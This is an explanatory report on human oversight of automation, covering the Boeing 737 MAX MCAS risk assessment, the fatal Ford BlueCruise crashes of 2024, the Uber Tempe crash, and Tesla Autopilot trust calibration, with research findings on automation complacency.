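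By the time the Ethiopian pilots flew, the industry had learned about MCAS. On 7 November 2018, the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual that described the repeated nose-down movements and told pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them in the cutout position for the rest of the flight. Regulators elsewhere, including Ethiopia's, ordered airlines to pass on Boeing's instructions but did not require formal training, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*.

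The *Statement of Michael Stumo* (2020), testimony to the US Senate by the father of a woman killed on Flight 302, cites an FAA assessment from December 2018 that projected at least 15 more MAX crashes if the aircraft was not fixed. Until the fix was ready, the FAA was again relying on pilots, who now had written instructions.

### The pilot response that Boeing assumed

Boeing had considered that MCAS might act by mistake. In 2012 it tested this in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, and pilots could recover with the control column alone. Boeing classified the hazard as "major", not "hazardous" or "catastrophic", meaning that it might reduce control or raise the crew's workload.

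The classification determines how reliable the equipment must be. The usual standard allows a major failure about once in 100,000 flight hours. It allows a catastrophic failure no more than about once in a billion flight hours and requires that no single fault can cause one.

According to the NTSB, Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the stabiliser's movement, counter it with the normal controls without exceptional skill or strength, trim away the extra force immediately, and follow any memorised procedure. Boeing used these assumptions for all its models, and they matched FAA guidance, so the mistake was not Boeing's alone. One case it assessed was a runaway lasting only three seconds, but the captains in the two accidents began trimming about 11 and 12 seconds after MCAS first moved the stabiliser.

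Boeing reassessed the hazard when it raised the limit to 2.5° in 2016. Pilots in the simulator rated the larger movement at low speed as "minor". The high-speed case still looked worse and had hardly changed, so the overall classification stayed at "major".

In the simulator tests, Boeing moved the stabiliser directly instead of giving MCAS the false sensor reading that would cause the failure. The test pilots therefore saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavy and watched the nose drop, but their columns did not shake and they saw no warning that their airspeed readings disagreed. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once would affect pilots' responses. It compared this to Air France 447, where a stream of messages also hid a single underlying fault.

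Boeing had also expected crews to recognise a continuous nose-down movement as a runaway stabiliser. But MCAS stopped whenever a pilot trimmed, then started again five seconds later, so the crews saw intermittent movement.

The reasoning behind the classification was close to circular. Boeing rated the failure as less severe because it expected the crew to catch it. With that rating, Boeing did not have to make MCAS compare the two sensors already on the aircraft. Without the comparison, crews were more likely to have to catch the failure. Nobody had measured how often they would succeed with all the alerts present, and a joint FAA and industry study had warned in 2002 that no method existed for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design.

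### A worked fault tree

Engineers use a fault tree to trace an accident back to the combinations of events that could cause it. When two events must both happen, they multiply the probability of the first by the probability of the second given that the first has happened. For a simplified MCAS, the aircraft is lost if the function acts on a false reading and the crew fails to recover:

P(loss) = P(false activation) × P(crew fails, given the false activation)

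Suppose that one sensor gives a false high reading once in 100,000 flight hours. A second design compares two sensors and turns MCAS off when they disagree, so MCAS acts wrongly only if both sensors are wrong in the same way. If that happens in 1% of sensor failures, MCAS acts wrongly once in 10 million flight hours. These figures are illustrative and do not come from Boeing.

| Crews who recover | Losses with one sensor | Losses with two sensors compared |
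|---|---|---|
| 9,999 in 10,000 | 1 per billion hours | 1 per 100 billion hours |
| 99 in 100 | 1 per 10 million hours | 1 per billion hours |
| 9 in 10 | 1 per million hours | 1 per 100 million hours |
| 1 in 3 | 1 per 150,000 hours | 1 per 15 million hours |

With one sensor, the design meets the standard for a catastrophic failure only if crews recover 9,999 times in 10,000. If they recover 90% of the time, a crash is a thousand times more likely, because the chance that they fail to recover rises from 0.01% to 10%. Comparing the sensors' readings makes a crash a hundred times less likely, however good the crew is.

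The calculation should use the probability that pilots recover when a false reading has both moved the stabiliser and set off the alerts. The simulator tests showed only how well pilots recover when the stabiliser moves and nothing else is wrong. A manufacturer that uses the simulator figure instead will make its design look safer than it is.

The bottom row uses the three flights described here, in which one of the three crews recovered. Three flights are too few to estimate a rate, but two failures in three would be extremely unlikely if the true success rate were anywhere near 9,999 in 10,000. Boeing's revised MCAS compares both sensors.

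### Would better-trained crews have coped?

Some people blame the pilots more than the aircraft, and they have good evidence. The crew that flew the same aircraft from Denpasar faced the same fault, had never heard of MCAS, and landed safely. On Flight 610, the captain held off MCAS for six minutes, but the first officer lost control a minute after taking over. The first officer's training records showed trouble with handling the aircraft and identifying checklists. KNKT's contributing factors, as the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives reproduces them, include weaknesses in handling, checklist use and communication that had appeared in training.

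The NTSB argued that the crew of Flight 302 could have recovered by following the procedures that existed at the time. Ethiopia's investigators named only MCAS as the probable cause, and both the NTSB and France's BEA took the unusual step of publishing separate comments, Flightradar24 reported. Neither side was entirely detached, since the Ethiopian state owns the airline and the NTSB took part on behalf of the United States, where Boeing designed the aircraft.

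The successful flight is weaker evidence than it first appears, because the crew did not recover in the way Boeing had assumed. While the captain was reaching for a checklist, an off-duty pilot in the cockpit's spare seat noticed that the aircraft was diving. The automatic movement did not stop until 2 minutes and 22 seconds after the captain declared an urgent problem, so this crew was not fast either. The captain later turned the motor back on, and MCAS resumed almost immediately. He then continued to Jakarta with the column still shaking, a decision KNKT called highly unusual.

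Boeing's own records also suggest that the design made the difference. Boeing 737 crews reported 27 cases of a shaking column during or shortly after take-off between 2001 and 2018. Eighteen flights returned, three diverted, and five, including the flight from Denpasar, continued to their destination; the outcome of the other is unknown. Crews could usually manage a false stall warning, but the accident crews had to do so while the stabiliser moved against their control inputs.

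Better training would probably have saved some of these lives, particularly if it had covered MCAS. But that does not justify the safety assessment, because an aircraft has to be safe with the pilots airlines actually employ. Some of them will have weaknesses or, as on Air France 447, no practice in the kind of flying they suddenly need. If nine in ten crews recovered instead of one in three, the risk in the fault tree would fall by a factor of less than seven, far less than it falls when the sensors are compared. KNKT likewise said that MCAS should have had a fail-safe design with redundancy, according to *MAX’s Return Delayed by FAA Reevaluation of 737 Safety Procedures*.

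### What the rules now require

FAA rules still let a manufacturer count on pilots to correct a failure. The aircraft must give pilots the information they need in time to act, and recovery must not require exceptional skill or strength. Alerts must also be easy to notice and understand when several occur together, but that requirement was already in force when the FAA approved the MAX.

In 2019 the NTSB asked the FAA to make manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany a failure, and to develop methods for testing assumptions about pilots. The FAA's *Notice 8110.119* explains that a rule issued in August 2024 standardised safety assessments across aircraft systems, including flight controls. The rule requires that no single failure lead to a catastrophe. However, a manufacturer that wrongly expects pilots to recover from a failure may still not classify it as catastrophic, which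 is the problem the MAX exposed.

*FAA Targets 2025 For Changed Product Rule Update* (Broderick) reports that the FAA planned to issue new guidance on judging pilots' reaction times by the end of 2025, but it is unclear whether the agency met that date. The FAA's interim policy also requires officials to ask at set points during certification whether a change has made a system novel or unusual. Such a check might have brought more attention to MCAS in 2016, when Boeing quadrupled its limit.

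It is also unsettled which pilots should take part in the tests. After the NTSB report, HeraldNet reported a suggestion that manufacturers test ordinary airline pilots as well as highly experienced test pilots. *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario Based Human Factors Evaluation*, a later paper from the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA), found that industry guidance still lacked detailed criteria for choosing a representative group. GAMA has also published a method for predicting crew errors during design, *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024).

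To address the MAX's alerts, Congress has required every new MAX to have additional safety features before it can receive its first airworthiness certificate. The requirement takes effect one year after the FAA approves the 737-10, the largest version, which was still awaiting approval in December 2025. According to the FAA (2025), Boeing has proposed two features for the 737-10: a third, calculated source of angle-of-attack data and a way for pilots to silence false stall and overspeed warnings.

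## Ford BlueCruise (2024): drivers asked to watch a car that steers itself

In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es hit stationary vehicles on US motorways eight days apart, and three people died. Both cars were steering themselves under BlueCruise, Ford's partial automation, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on approved motorways as long as they watch the road. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or swerved. Ford relied on drivers to notice whatever the car missed, and it fitted a camera to check that they were looking. These were ordinary drivers, unlike the trained airline pilots Boeing had relied on to notice a fault on the 737 MAX within seconds.

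The fullest account is the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). BlueCruise combines adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and a gap to the car in front, with a system that keeps the car centred in its lane. A camera on the steering column tracks the driver's eyes and head. If the driver looks away from the road for five continuous seconds, the car warns them. If they still do not look back, the warnings become more insistent and the car eventually slows down.

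The cruise control also has a limit that mattered in both crashes. Ford designed it not to slow down, above 65 mph (105 km/h), for a vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving. At long range the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and braking hard for no reason is dangerous too. The owner's manual says that the system does not avoid crashes, but it does not mention the 65 mph limit. Automatic emergency braking, a separate system, was switched on in both cars but did not apply the brakes. Drivers therefore had to notice and respond to stopped cars on fast roads themselves, though few could have known how little the car would help.

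### San Antonio: one second of looking in five

At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February, a Mach-E travelling at 74.7 mph hit a Honda CR-V that had stopped in the middle lane of Interstate 10. The Honda's driver died. His blood alcohol was about four times the Texas legal limit for driving, but investigators could not establish why he had stopped.

The road was straight and lit, and the Honda was in view for about 400 metres, or 12 seconds at the Ford's speed. Shortly before, a woman driving manually had narrowly avoided the Honda by changing lanes. The Ford driver was following directions on the central screen to a charging station. The camera system recorded where he looked in the last five seconds.

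| Where the driver looked | Time | Distance the car covered |
|---|---|---|
| Central screen | 1.4 seconds | 47 metres |
| Road | 0.4 seconds | 13 metres |
| Central screen | 1.6 seconds | 53 metres |
| Road | 0.4 seconds | 13 metres |
| Central screen | 1.0 second | 33 metres |
| Road | 0.2 seconds | 7 metres |

The car covered about 167 metres in total, and the driver was looking at the road for 33 of them. Every glance at the road reset the five-second timer, so no warning sounded, and the system classed him as attentive with medium to high confidence. Under that rule, a driver could alternate indefinitely between looking away for 4.8 seconds and looking back for 0.2, and so spend 96% of the time looking elsewhere without setting off a warning.

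He had received warnings 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, after longer looks away. When the second one sounded, the Honda was about 270 metres ahead and in plain view. The warning did not escalate, so he apparently looked up long enough for the camera to register it and then went back to the screen.

A simulator study by Horrey and Wickens, which the NTSB cites, gives an idea of how dangerous such glances are. Drivers steering by hand looked down at a task inside the car, and on rare occasions a hazard appeared just as they looked up, about 2.5 seconds from a collision. After glances of less than 1.1 seconds, they reacted in 1.5 seconds on average and hit nothing. After glances of more than 1.6 seconds, they took 2 seconds and crashed more often. The San Antonio driver's longest look at the road in those five seconds lasted 0.4 seconds, shorter than either reaction time.

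The driver told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention, and told the police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." The police found no sign that he was intoxicated. He had bought the car new, driven it nearly 12,000 miles and understood what BlueCruise was supposed to do, so ignorance of the system is a poor explanation for the crash.

### Philadelphia: a phone that counted as the road

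There was more evidence against the Philadelphia driver. At 3:16 a.m. on 3 March, her Mach-E was doing 72 mph through roadworks on Interstate 95, where the limit was 45. It hit a Hyundai Elantra whose driver had stopped in the left lane to help the driver of a broken-down Toyota Prius, and both men died.

The NTSB estimated the Ford driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, around twice Pennsylvania's legal limit for driving of 0.08. She had also used cannabis, but the blood test could not show whether it was still affecting her.

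The camera registered the driver as looking at the road throughout the last five seconds before impact. A picture it took two seconds before impact shows her holding a dark object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel. Her phone records show no call or text message then, but investigators never got access to the phone and could not tell whether she was using an app.

Investigators tested whether the camera would have detected the driver using a phone. In a parked Mach-E, another driver copied her posture and looked at a phone held above the wheel. The system classed his gaze as directed at the windscreen whether he held the phone upright or sideways. The camera points up at the driver's face from the steering column, so it can estimate the direction of the eyes but cannot detect an object between the wheel and the windscreen. The test covered one man in one position, and it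 shows only that she could have used her phone undetected. Still, a driver who looks towards the windscreen for five seconds without responding to a stopped car is probably not watching the road.

Her speed left her much less time to react. The Elantra was visible from at least 160 metres, which gave her five seconds at 71 mph and would have given her nearly eight at the speed limit. She may have had less, because a car just ahead of her may have hidden the stopped vehicles until it swerved around them. BlueCruise did not limit her speed. Ford offers a version of cruise control that follows the posted limit, but drivers can use BlueCruise without it, and even with it they can choose to go 20 mph over.

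Automation's role in this crash is harder to judge. The driver was drunk and going 27 mph over the limit, which is dangerous in any car. The car's data also show that she looked away from the road at 77 mph shortly before she switched BlueCruise on. The automation may have made it easier for her to hold a phone in front of her face, but the San Antonio crash is much better evidence that a sober, experienced driver can fail to watch the road while the car steers itself.

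### Why people are bad at watching automation

Part of the problem is that drivers rarely encounter the hazards they are asked to watch for. In laboratory tests cited by the NTSB, people watched short clips of driving and had to spot sudden, obvious hazards. When only 1% of the clips contained a hazard, they missed it 57% of the time. People often miss what they don't expect, and few drivers expect a parked car in the middle lane at night.

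Fading vigilance, which Bainbridge described as setting in after about half an hour, is a weak explanation here. The San Antonio driver was in the 26th minute of his trip and had switched between manual and automatic driving several times. The Philadelphia driver had been in hands-free mode for only 86 seconds.

Automation complacency fits better. It means checking an automatic system less often than its failure rate warrants, and it does not require a tired or bored operator. *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the standard experiment. Twenty-four volunteers used a simplified flight simulation on a computer. They kept a marker on target and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. Sixteen faults occurred every ten minutes, and the volunteers had to catch the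 ones the automation missed.

For some volunteers, the automation caught a constant number of the 16 faults in every ten-minute period, either 14 or 9. For the others, it alternated between the two rates. Volunteers with the constant automation detected 33% of the faults it missed, and those with the alternating automation detected 82%. In a second experiment, the volunteers only had to watch the gauges, and they caught nearly all the misses.

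The participants were therefore able to monitor the automation, but they stopped when they had other work to do and it behaved consistently. A BlueCruise driver is in much the same position, because the car behaves consistently for hours and there is a screen within reach. However, the experiment's automation failed every few minutes, while a car may go for months without missing anything important. It would be surprising if drivers did better with so many fewer failures to remind them to watch.

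Drivers' complacency is understandable because they can learn very little about the risk from their own experience. If something has not gone wrong in *n* independent trials, one can conclude with 95% confidence only that it happens less than about 3 times in *n*. Suppose the San Antonio driver had used BlueCruise for all of his 11,970 miles without a dangerous failure. He could then have ruled out only a failure rate worse than about one in 4,000 miles. There is roughly one death per 80 million miles driven on US roads, so a system could be thousands of times more dangerous than ordinary driving and still seem flawless to its owner.

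### Does a paid monitor do better?

Car owners get no training in monitoring, and nobody supervises them. Uber, by contrast, had an employee in Tempe, Arizona, whose whole job was to monitor a test car. On the night of 18 March 2018, the car was driving itself when it hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road.

The NTSB's 2019 report on that crash found that the car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept reclassifying her and did not predict her path correctly. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She had spent about a third of the trip looking down, including nearly all of the last six seconds, and looked up about one second before impact. She had ridden the same route more than 70 times with the car driving itself.

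The investigators blamed both the operator's distraction and Uber's failure to do anything effective about complacency. A few months earlier, the company had cut the crew in each car from two people to one. It filmed its operators, but supervisors seldom watched the recordings. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Prosecutors had decided years earlier not to charge Uber.

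Professionals may well be better monitors on average, but we can't determine that from one crash. Test operators drove millions of miles for several companies, and Tempe was the only death of this kind. But training and pay were clearly not enough on their own. A second person in the car, or a supervisor who looked at the video, would have had a good chance of catching a habit that took up a third of the trip. The owner of a Mach-E has neither, so only the camera is left to detect such a habit.

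### What drivers do when the car steers

Researchers have put cameras in cars to study how ordinary drivers use partial automation. According to the NTSB's summary, drivers using it handle phones and screens more than when driving manually, and look away from the road for longer at a time.

Much of this work comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, and MIT's AgeLab. In *Disengagement from Driving When Using Automation During a 4-week Field Trial*, Reagan and colleagues (2021) lent cars to 20 volunteers in Massachusetts for a month. Ten of the volunteers got a Volvo that could steer itself within its lane. By the end, they were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement while using the system as they had been at the start. A later study by the same group, which the NTSB also cites, found that improving a system can make drivers less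 attentive. Drivers multitasked considerably more with a newer version of one maker's system, which could steer for longer without interruption.

Car makers hope that reminders will counteract this. In *Finding Windows of Opportunity*, Mueller and colleagues (2025) gave 14 people a Tesla Model 3 for a month. The car required hands on the wheel and warned drivers when it sensed none, on average once every 3.2 miles that the system was in use. After the first week, the rate at which warnings escalated fell by 64%, because drivers had learned to nudge the wheel at the first one.

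This is less encouraging than it looks, because the drivers were also more likely to be looking away or doing something else around the time of a warning than at other times. Over the weeks, as they learned what the system allowed, they took their hands off the wheel again sooner after a warning stopped. The San Antonio driver may have been doing something similar with his eyes, knowingly or not.

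These studies are small, and the volunteers knew they were on camera, which probably made them behave better than usual. Selection is also a problem, because people turn on partial automation when the road is easy, which is also when a manual driver would be most tempted to glance at a phone. The month-long trials avoid some of this by comparing the same drivers over time. But they measure distraction, not crashes, and a distracted driver in a car that mostly steers well could in principle be safer than an attentive driver in a car without automation.

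### Whether partial automation prevents crashes

Insurance and police records should show whether partial automation prevents crashes. In *Convenience or Safety System?*, Cicchino (2024), of the IIHS, compared Nissan Rogues from model years 2017–2019 and BMWs from 2013–2017 that had partial automation with the same or similar cars that had only crash-avoidance features, such as emergency braking and lane-departure warnings. Crash-avoidance features do reduce crashes, but after adjusting for factors such as headlight quality, she found that partial automation brought no further reduction.

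The result is weak evidence about whether the system makes driving safer or more dangerous, because records show which cars had it but usually not whether it was on. Suppose owners use it for 20% of their miles, all on motorways with half the crash rate of the other roads they drive. Those miles would account for about 11% of their crashes. If the system halved crashes while it was on, the car's overall crash rate would fall by less than 6%. If it increased them by half, the overall rate would rise by the same amount. Other differences between cars and drivers could mask either effect.

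The cars are also old. All of them were designed to be driven with hands on the wheel, and none had a system like BlueCruise, which monitors the driver with a camera. Newer cars steer better, which may prevent some crashes but may also make drivers more distracted. The NTSB still relied on this comparison when it reviewed the evidence in March 2026, and it described the safety benefit of partial automation as uncertain. There is no good evidence that these systems make driving more dangerous overall, but the companies selling them cannot point to independent evidence that the automated steering saves lives.

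### Why the crash reports cannot rank makers

Since 2021 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, has required manufacturers to report serious crashes in which a partial automation system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. By December 2025 Tesla had reported 2,439 crashes, about 85% of the total. The next two manufacturers had reported 99 and 60, and Ford had reported about 35.

These figures do not reliably rank manufacturers, because a manufacturer can report only the crashes it hears about. Data transmitted by the car was the source for 83% of Tesla's reports. Ford also has programmes that collect data from its cars, but it did not design them to flag crashes, and they do not transmit whether an airbag deployed. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when the NTSB called about it.

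Ford probably never learned of many less severe crashes. Three of its 35 reports involved deaths, but serious crashes usually outnumber fatal ones by far more than ten to one. Even a complete list would not give a crash rate, because the order does not require makers to report how many miles their customers drive with the system on, and Tesla's customers may drive a great many. In 2017 the NTSB asked NHTSA to collect this mileage data, and the NTSB has now closed the request as unacceptably handled.

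The list is still useful for finding individual crashes worth investigating, but it cannot establish whether Tesla's system is more dangerous than Ford's.

### Rules for watching the driver

If drivers can't be relied on to watch the car, the obvious solution is to monitor them. Older systems only sense whether drivers are turning the wheel slightly, not where they are looking. The NTSB acknowledges that Ford's camera was an improvement. In tests published in 2022 by AAA, the US motoring association, when a driver was looking down, cameras gave a warning about 50 seconds sooner on average than steering-wheel sensors did.

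No US rule sets a minimum standard for such monitoring, but Europe is stricter. The EU has required distraction warnings in new models since 2024, and the requirement applies to all new cars from July 2026. Euro NCAP, the safety-rating programme, requires eye tracking for its top ratings.

| | Long look away | Repeated short glances | Phone at the top of the wheel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 Mach-E | Warning after 5 seconds | Ignored, since 0.2 seconds of looking at the road resets the timer | Not detected |
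| Euro NCAP's top ratings | Warning after 3 seconds | Warning after a total of 10 seconds away in any 30, and only a 2-second look resets the count | Must be detected |
| NTSB's 2026 recommendation to NHTSA | Warnings timed to minimise looking away, with no figure given | Must be counted | Must be told apart from looking at the road |

UN Regulation 171 took effect in 2024 and applies to partial automation in many countries outside North America. It allows up to five seconds before the car has to tell a driver who has looked away to look back at the road, which is closer to Ford's timing.

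The IIHS rates monitoring differently, checking, among other things, whether a system notices a driver holding something like a phone and whether a weight hung on the wheel can fool it. In its first ratings, in March 2024, it gave 11 of 14 systems, including BlueCruise, a "poor". The NTSB writes that the institute rated BlueCruise favourably compared with other makers' systems, but that comparison mainly reflects how poorly the other systems did.

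Euro NCAP's rules might have saved the driver of the Honda in San Antonio, because they would have brought the second warning forward by at least two seconds, to about ten seconds before impact, when the Honda was already in view. The rule on repeated glances is less certain to have helped. The NTSB says the Ford driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, but that total includes most of a long glance that ended 29 seconds before the crash, so most of that glance fell outside the 30 seconds. The data firmly show that the driver looked away for at least five seconds before the second warning and for four of the last five seconds before the crash. Those nine seconds are just short of the ten that would trigger a warning, although three seconds in between are unrecorded. A driver could also stay within the rule by looking ahead for little more than two seconds in every twelve.

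The Philadelphia case is clearer, because Euro NCAP's test includes a phone held in almost exactly that position. But a warning about the phone would not have made the driver sober or slowed the car. Stopping her from driving drunk would have taken something like the alcohol detection that the NTSB has been asking NHTSA to require since 2022. Congress told the Department of Transportation to issue such a rule by November 2024, but the department missed the deadline.

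Looking at the road may not be enough to prevent a crash. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018), 76 people supervised a very reliable self-steering car on a test track for about half an hour. The car then headed for a stationary car or a large bag that it would not avoid. The researchers had told the drivers that the system had limits, and reminders had kept their eyes on the road. Twenty-one still crashed while looking straight at what was ahead, so an eye-tracking camera would not have warned them. Many of them crashed because they expected the car to avoid the obstacle.

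Better monitoring still seems worth having. It adds little cost in a car that already has the camera, and it would catch the obvious cases, including both of these crashes. The evidence shows that it changes where people look, but nobody has yet shown whether it reduces crashes, or by how much.

### Ford's answer

Ford responded to the findings by pointing out, correctly, that the NTSB had not found a defect in BlueCruise. Boeing said something similar about its autothrottle after Asiana 214. The BlueCruise camera was working as Ford had designed it when it registered a 0.2-second glance as attention.

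The NTSB listed four deficiencies in BlueCruise's design: drivers can switch off emergency braking while the system is on, use it without the speed-limit feature, set that feature to 20 mph over the limit, and go hands-free through roadworks. NHTSA, not the NTSB, is responsible for declaring a defect in the legal sense, and it can order a recall. It opened an investigation of BlueCruise in April 2024 and upgraded it in January 2025.

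In letters of 14 April 2026, the NTSB (2026) asked Ford to make its driver monitoring count repeated short glances and recognise a phone in the driver's line of sight, and to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use. Both requests cover only new vehicles, so Mach-Es already on the road would not benefit unless Ford chose to update them. The NTSB also asked the Department of Transportation for guidelines on designs that keep drivers involved, to reduce reliance on detecting inattention.

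Some existing systems hold the lane a little less exactly and let the driver steer along with the car. The NTSB cites research suggesting that drivers stay more engaged when they can feel that the steering is imperfect. Drivers get this benefit only with their hands on the wheel, so Ford could not provide it without giving up hands-free driving, the feature that BlueCruise customers pay for.

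## Tesla Autopilot and Full Self-Driving: how much drivers trust the system

Tesla has sold partial automation as Autopilot, which steers and controls speed within a lane, and Full Self-Driving (FSD), which also changes lanes and responds to traffic signals. With both, the driver is still responsible for watching the road. According to The Straits Times' *Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says*, NHTSA has opened nearly 50 special investigations since 2016 into Tesla crashes that it believed involved these systems, with about two dozen reported deaths. Investigators of the Ford crashes concentrated on where drivers looked, but in the Tesla cases they have also had to ask what drivers believed the car would do.

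In May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot drove under a lorry trailer crossing the highway, killing the Tesla's driver. Neither he nor the car braked. The NTSB found that Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, and that the car had sensed his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time.

In March 2018, in Mountain View, California, Autopilot steered a Model X out of its lane and into the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph, killing the driver. The NTSB concluded that he was probably distracted by a game on his phone. He had told his family that the car had steered towards the same barrier on earlier trips.

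The NTSB cited overreliance on Autopilot in both the Williston and Mountain View crashes. That describes Williston well enough, but it leaves most of the Mountain View driver's behavior unexplained, since he knew of a fault at a specific place and still wasn't watching when he got there.

### What trust rests on

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), which later research often starts from, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will help someone who has something to lose reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is a behaviour, such as leaving Autopilot on. Beliefs about the system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on it, and the driver acts on that intention if circumstances allow. A tired driver may switch on a system he distrusts, so how much people use a system is a poor measure of how much they trust it.

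Trust rests on three kinds of information: what the system does, including its track record (performance); how it works and whether its methods suit the situation (process); and what its designers built it for (purpose). Tesla owners see much of the system's performance but can hardly inspect its software, and they learn its purpose from the manual, the advertising and the product's name. According to Lee and See, trust based on only one of these kinds of information tends to be fragile.

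They also distinguish several ways in which trust can match or fail to match a system. Calibration is the match between trust and capability. Too much trust leads to misuse, and too little leads to disuse, in which people reject useful help. Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes. A driver's trust has poor resolution if he trusts the car almost as much in fog as in sunshine, even though it performs far worse in fog.

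Trust can be specific in two ways. With high functional specificity, a driver trusts each function separately, for example relying on the car to hold its lane but not to stop for a parked lorry. With high temporal specificity, trust rises and falls with conditions from moment to moment. The Mountain View driver knew enough to distrust the system in a very specific way, but that knowledge apparently did not affect what he did on the morning of the crash.

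Tesla drivers also show disuse. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* reports an interview with a driver whose car suddenly braked from 80 mph to about 40 on an interstate, in the middle of the day and in perfect weather. He did not use the system for about a month afterwards. Drivers will notice needless braking, but they won't learn that the car would fail to detect a stopped lorry unless they encounter one. Experience can therefore make people too wary of some faults and not wary enough of others.

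Misuse also isn't simply the result of a trusting personality. Lee and See cite an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency caught 53.4% of an automatic system's failures, compared with 18.7% for low scorers. Trusting people may adjust their trust more readily, but Lee and See suggest this only as a possibility to investigate.

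### What a clean record teaches

A long run without failure is good evidence that the system is reliable in the conditions that made up most of the run, but it provides little evidence about rare conditions, which may be where the system fails.

Suppose a system fails once per 100,000 miles in easy conditions and once per 100 miles in hard ones, such as low sun on a wet road. If hard conditions make up 1% of driving, the system fails about once every 9,100 miles overall, and 91% of its failures happen in hard conditions. These figures are invented, but the pattern is plausible for a system that depends on cameras.

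An owner who drives 5,000 miles covers only 50 of them in hard conditions. He has about a 58% chance of seeing no failure at all, even though the car fails once every hundred miles in those conditions. Even an owner who learned the correct average failure rate would underestimate the rate in low sun by a factor of about ninety, so his trust would be well calibrated overall but have almost no resolution.

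Kyle Shanahan, an American football coach, had used FSD for years before he crashed in 2026. According to Carscoops' *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer*, he told reporters that he had wrongly assumed the system was on and bent down to pick up his phone. The car veered into oncoming traffic. He said that at 20 mph with the system on he had "zero worries". This was mode confusion, as on the Manawanui, where the crew made the opposite mistake of thinking the autopilot was off. Shanahan's trust in FSD made the confusion more dangerous because he saw no need to check that the car was steering.

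How fast trust adjusts matters too. Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, put 16 people in a driving simulator and asked them at junctions how much they trusted the automation. In their model, trust changes once a second:

trust next = *a* × trust now + *b* × difficulty of the road + *c*

Perceived risk and mental workload follow equations of the same form. The driver uses the automation if trust is above a personal threshold, perceived risk is below one, or workload is above one. Trust, perceived risk or both explained most participants' choices, and workload mattered for only one person.

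The number *a* sets how quickly trust adjusts. If it were 0.99, trust would take about 69 seconds to move halfway to its new level after the road became harder. A car at 110 km/h covers about 2.1 kilometres in that time, so the driver could pass the roadworks before his trust had adjusted. The experiment cannot show how trust responds to failure, because the automation never failed.

### Does a more reliable car make driving safer?

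Harm depends on how often the car fails and how often the driver misses the failure. If a car fails once every 1,000 miles and its driver misses 5% of the failures, one failure goes uncorrected every 20,000 miles. If engineers make the car ten times more reliable but the driver then misses 50% of the failures, the rate of uncorrected failures stays the same.

| The car fails | The driver misses | Nobody corrects |
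|---|---|---|
| Once per 1,000 miles | 5% | 1 failure per 20,000 miles |
| Once per 10,000 miles | 5% | 1 per 200,000 miles |
| Once per 10,000 miles | 50% | 1 per 20,000 miles |
| Once per 10,000 miles | 80% | 1 per 12,500 miles |
| Once per 100,000 miles | 100% | 1 per 100,000 miles |

The bottom row shows the limit of the argument. A driver who starts by missing 5% of failures can get at most twenty times worse, so once the car is more than twenty times as reliable as it was, it is safer even if the driver has stopped watching altogether. The danger lies in between, when the car is reliable enough that drivers watch it less but not yet reliable enough to be safe without their attention. This assumes that all failures are equally serious, but those that remain after years of engineering may well be more serious.

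Nobody outside the companies can say where real systems lie on this table. To place them, researchers would need the failure rate for each software version in each kind of condition, including failures that drivers caught, and the share of failures that drivers missed. Makers can record every time a driver takes over, but many takeovers are unnecessary, so someone would have to work out what the car would have done if the driver hadn't intervened. Researchers would also need to follow the same drivers over several versions, since people who buy the newest software may differ from those who don't.

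Asking drivers how much they trust the system cannot replace other measures. Feng (2026), in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, treats reported trust, willingness to delegate, actual use and understanding of the system's limits as things researchers need to measure separately. Readiness to take over also needs its own measure, since a driver can distrust a car and still be unable to correct it.

### Looking at the obstacle and hitting it

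The best evidence that what drivers believe about the system matters separately from their attention comes from *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, a Volvo test-track study by Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018). The researchers varied what 106 drivers learned beforehand and what reminders they got. After half an hour, the car each driver was following swerved round an obstacle. In 76 cases the driver's own car would not brake, and 21 of those drivers hit the obstacle while looking at it.

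| Drivers | Preparation | Reminders | Obstacle | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Brief instruction to supervise a "self-driving car" | None | Dummy car, for which the test car braked | 6 steered, only 1 of them before the car braked |
| 16 | Two-page manual on the car's limits and the driver's duty | To watch the road | Rubbish bag | 5 crashed |
| 30 | Half-hour class on the limits, with videos | To watch the road | Bag or dummy car | 7 crashed |
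| 30 | The same class | To watch the road and hold the wheel | Bag or dummy car | 9 crashed |

The reminders worked as intended. Without them, 11 of 30 drivers looked away for more than eight seconds at a stretch, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. None of the 16 drivers who got reminders looked away that long. But holding the wheel brought no clear benefit, and seven of the nine drivers who crashed in the last group had their hands on it.

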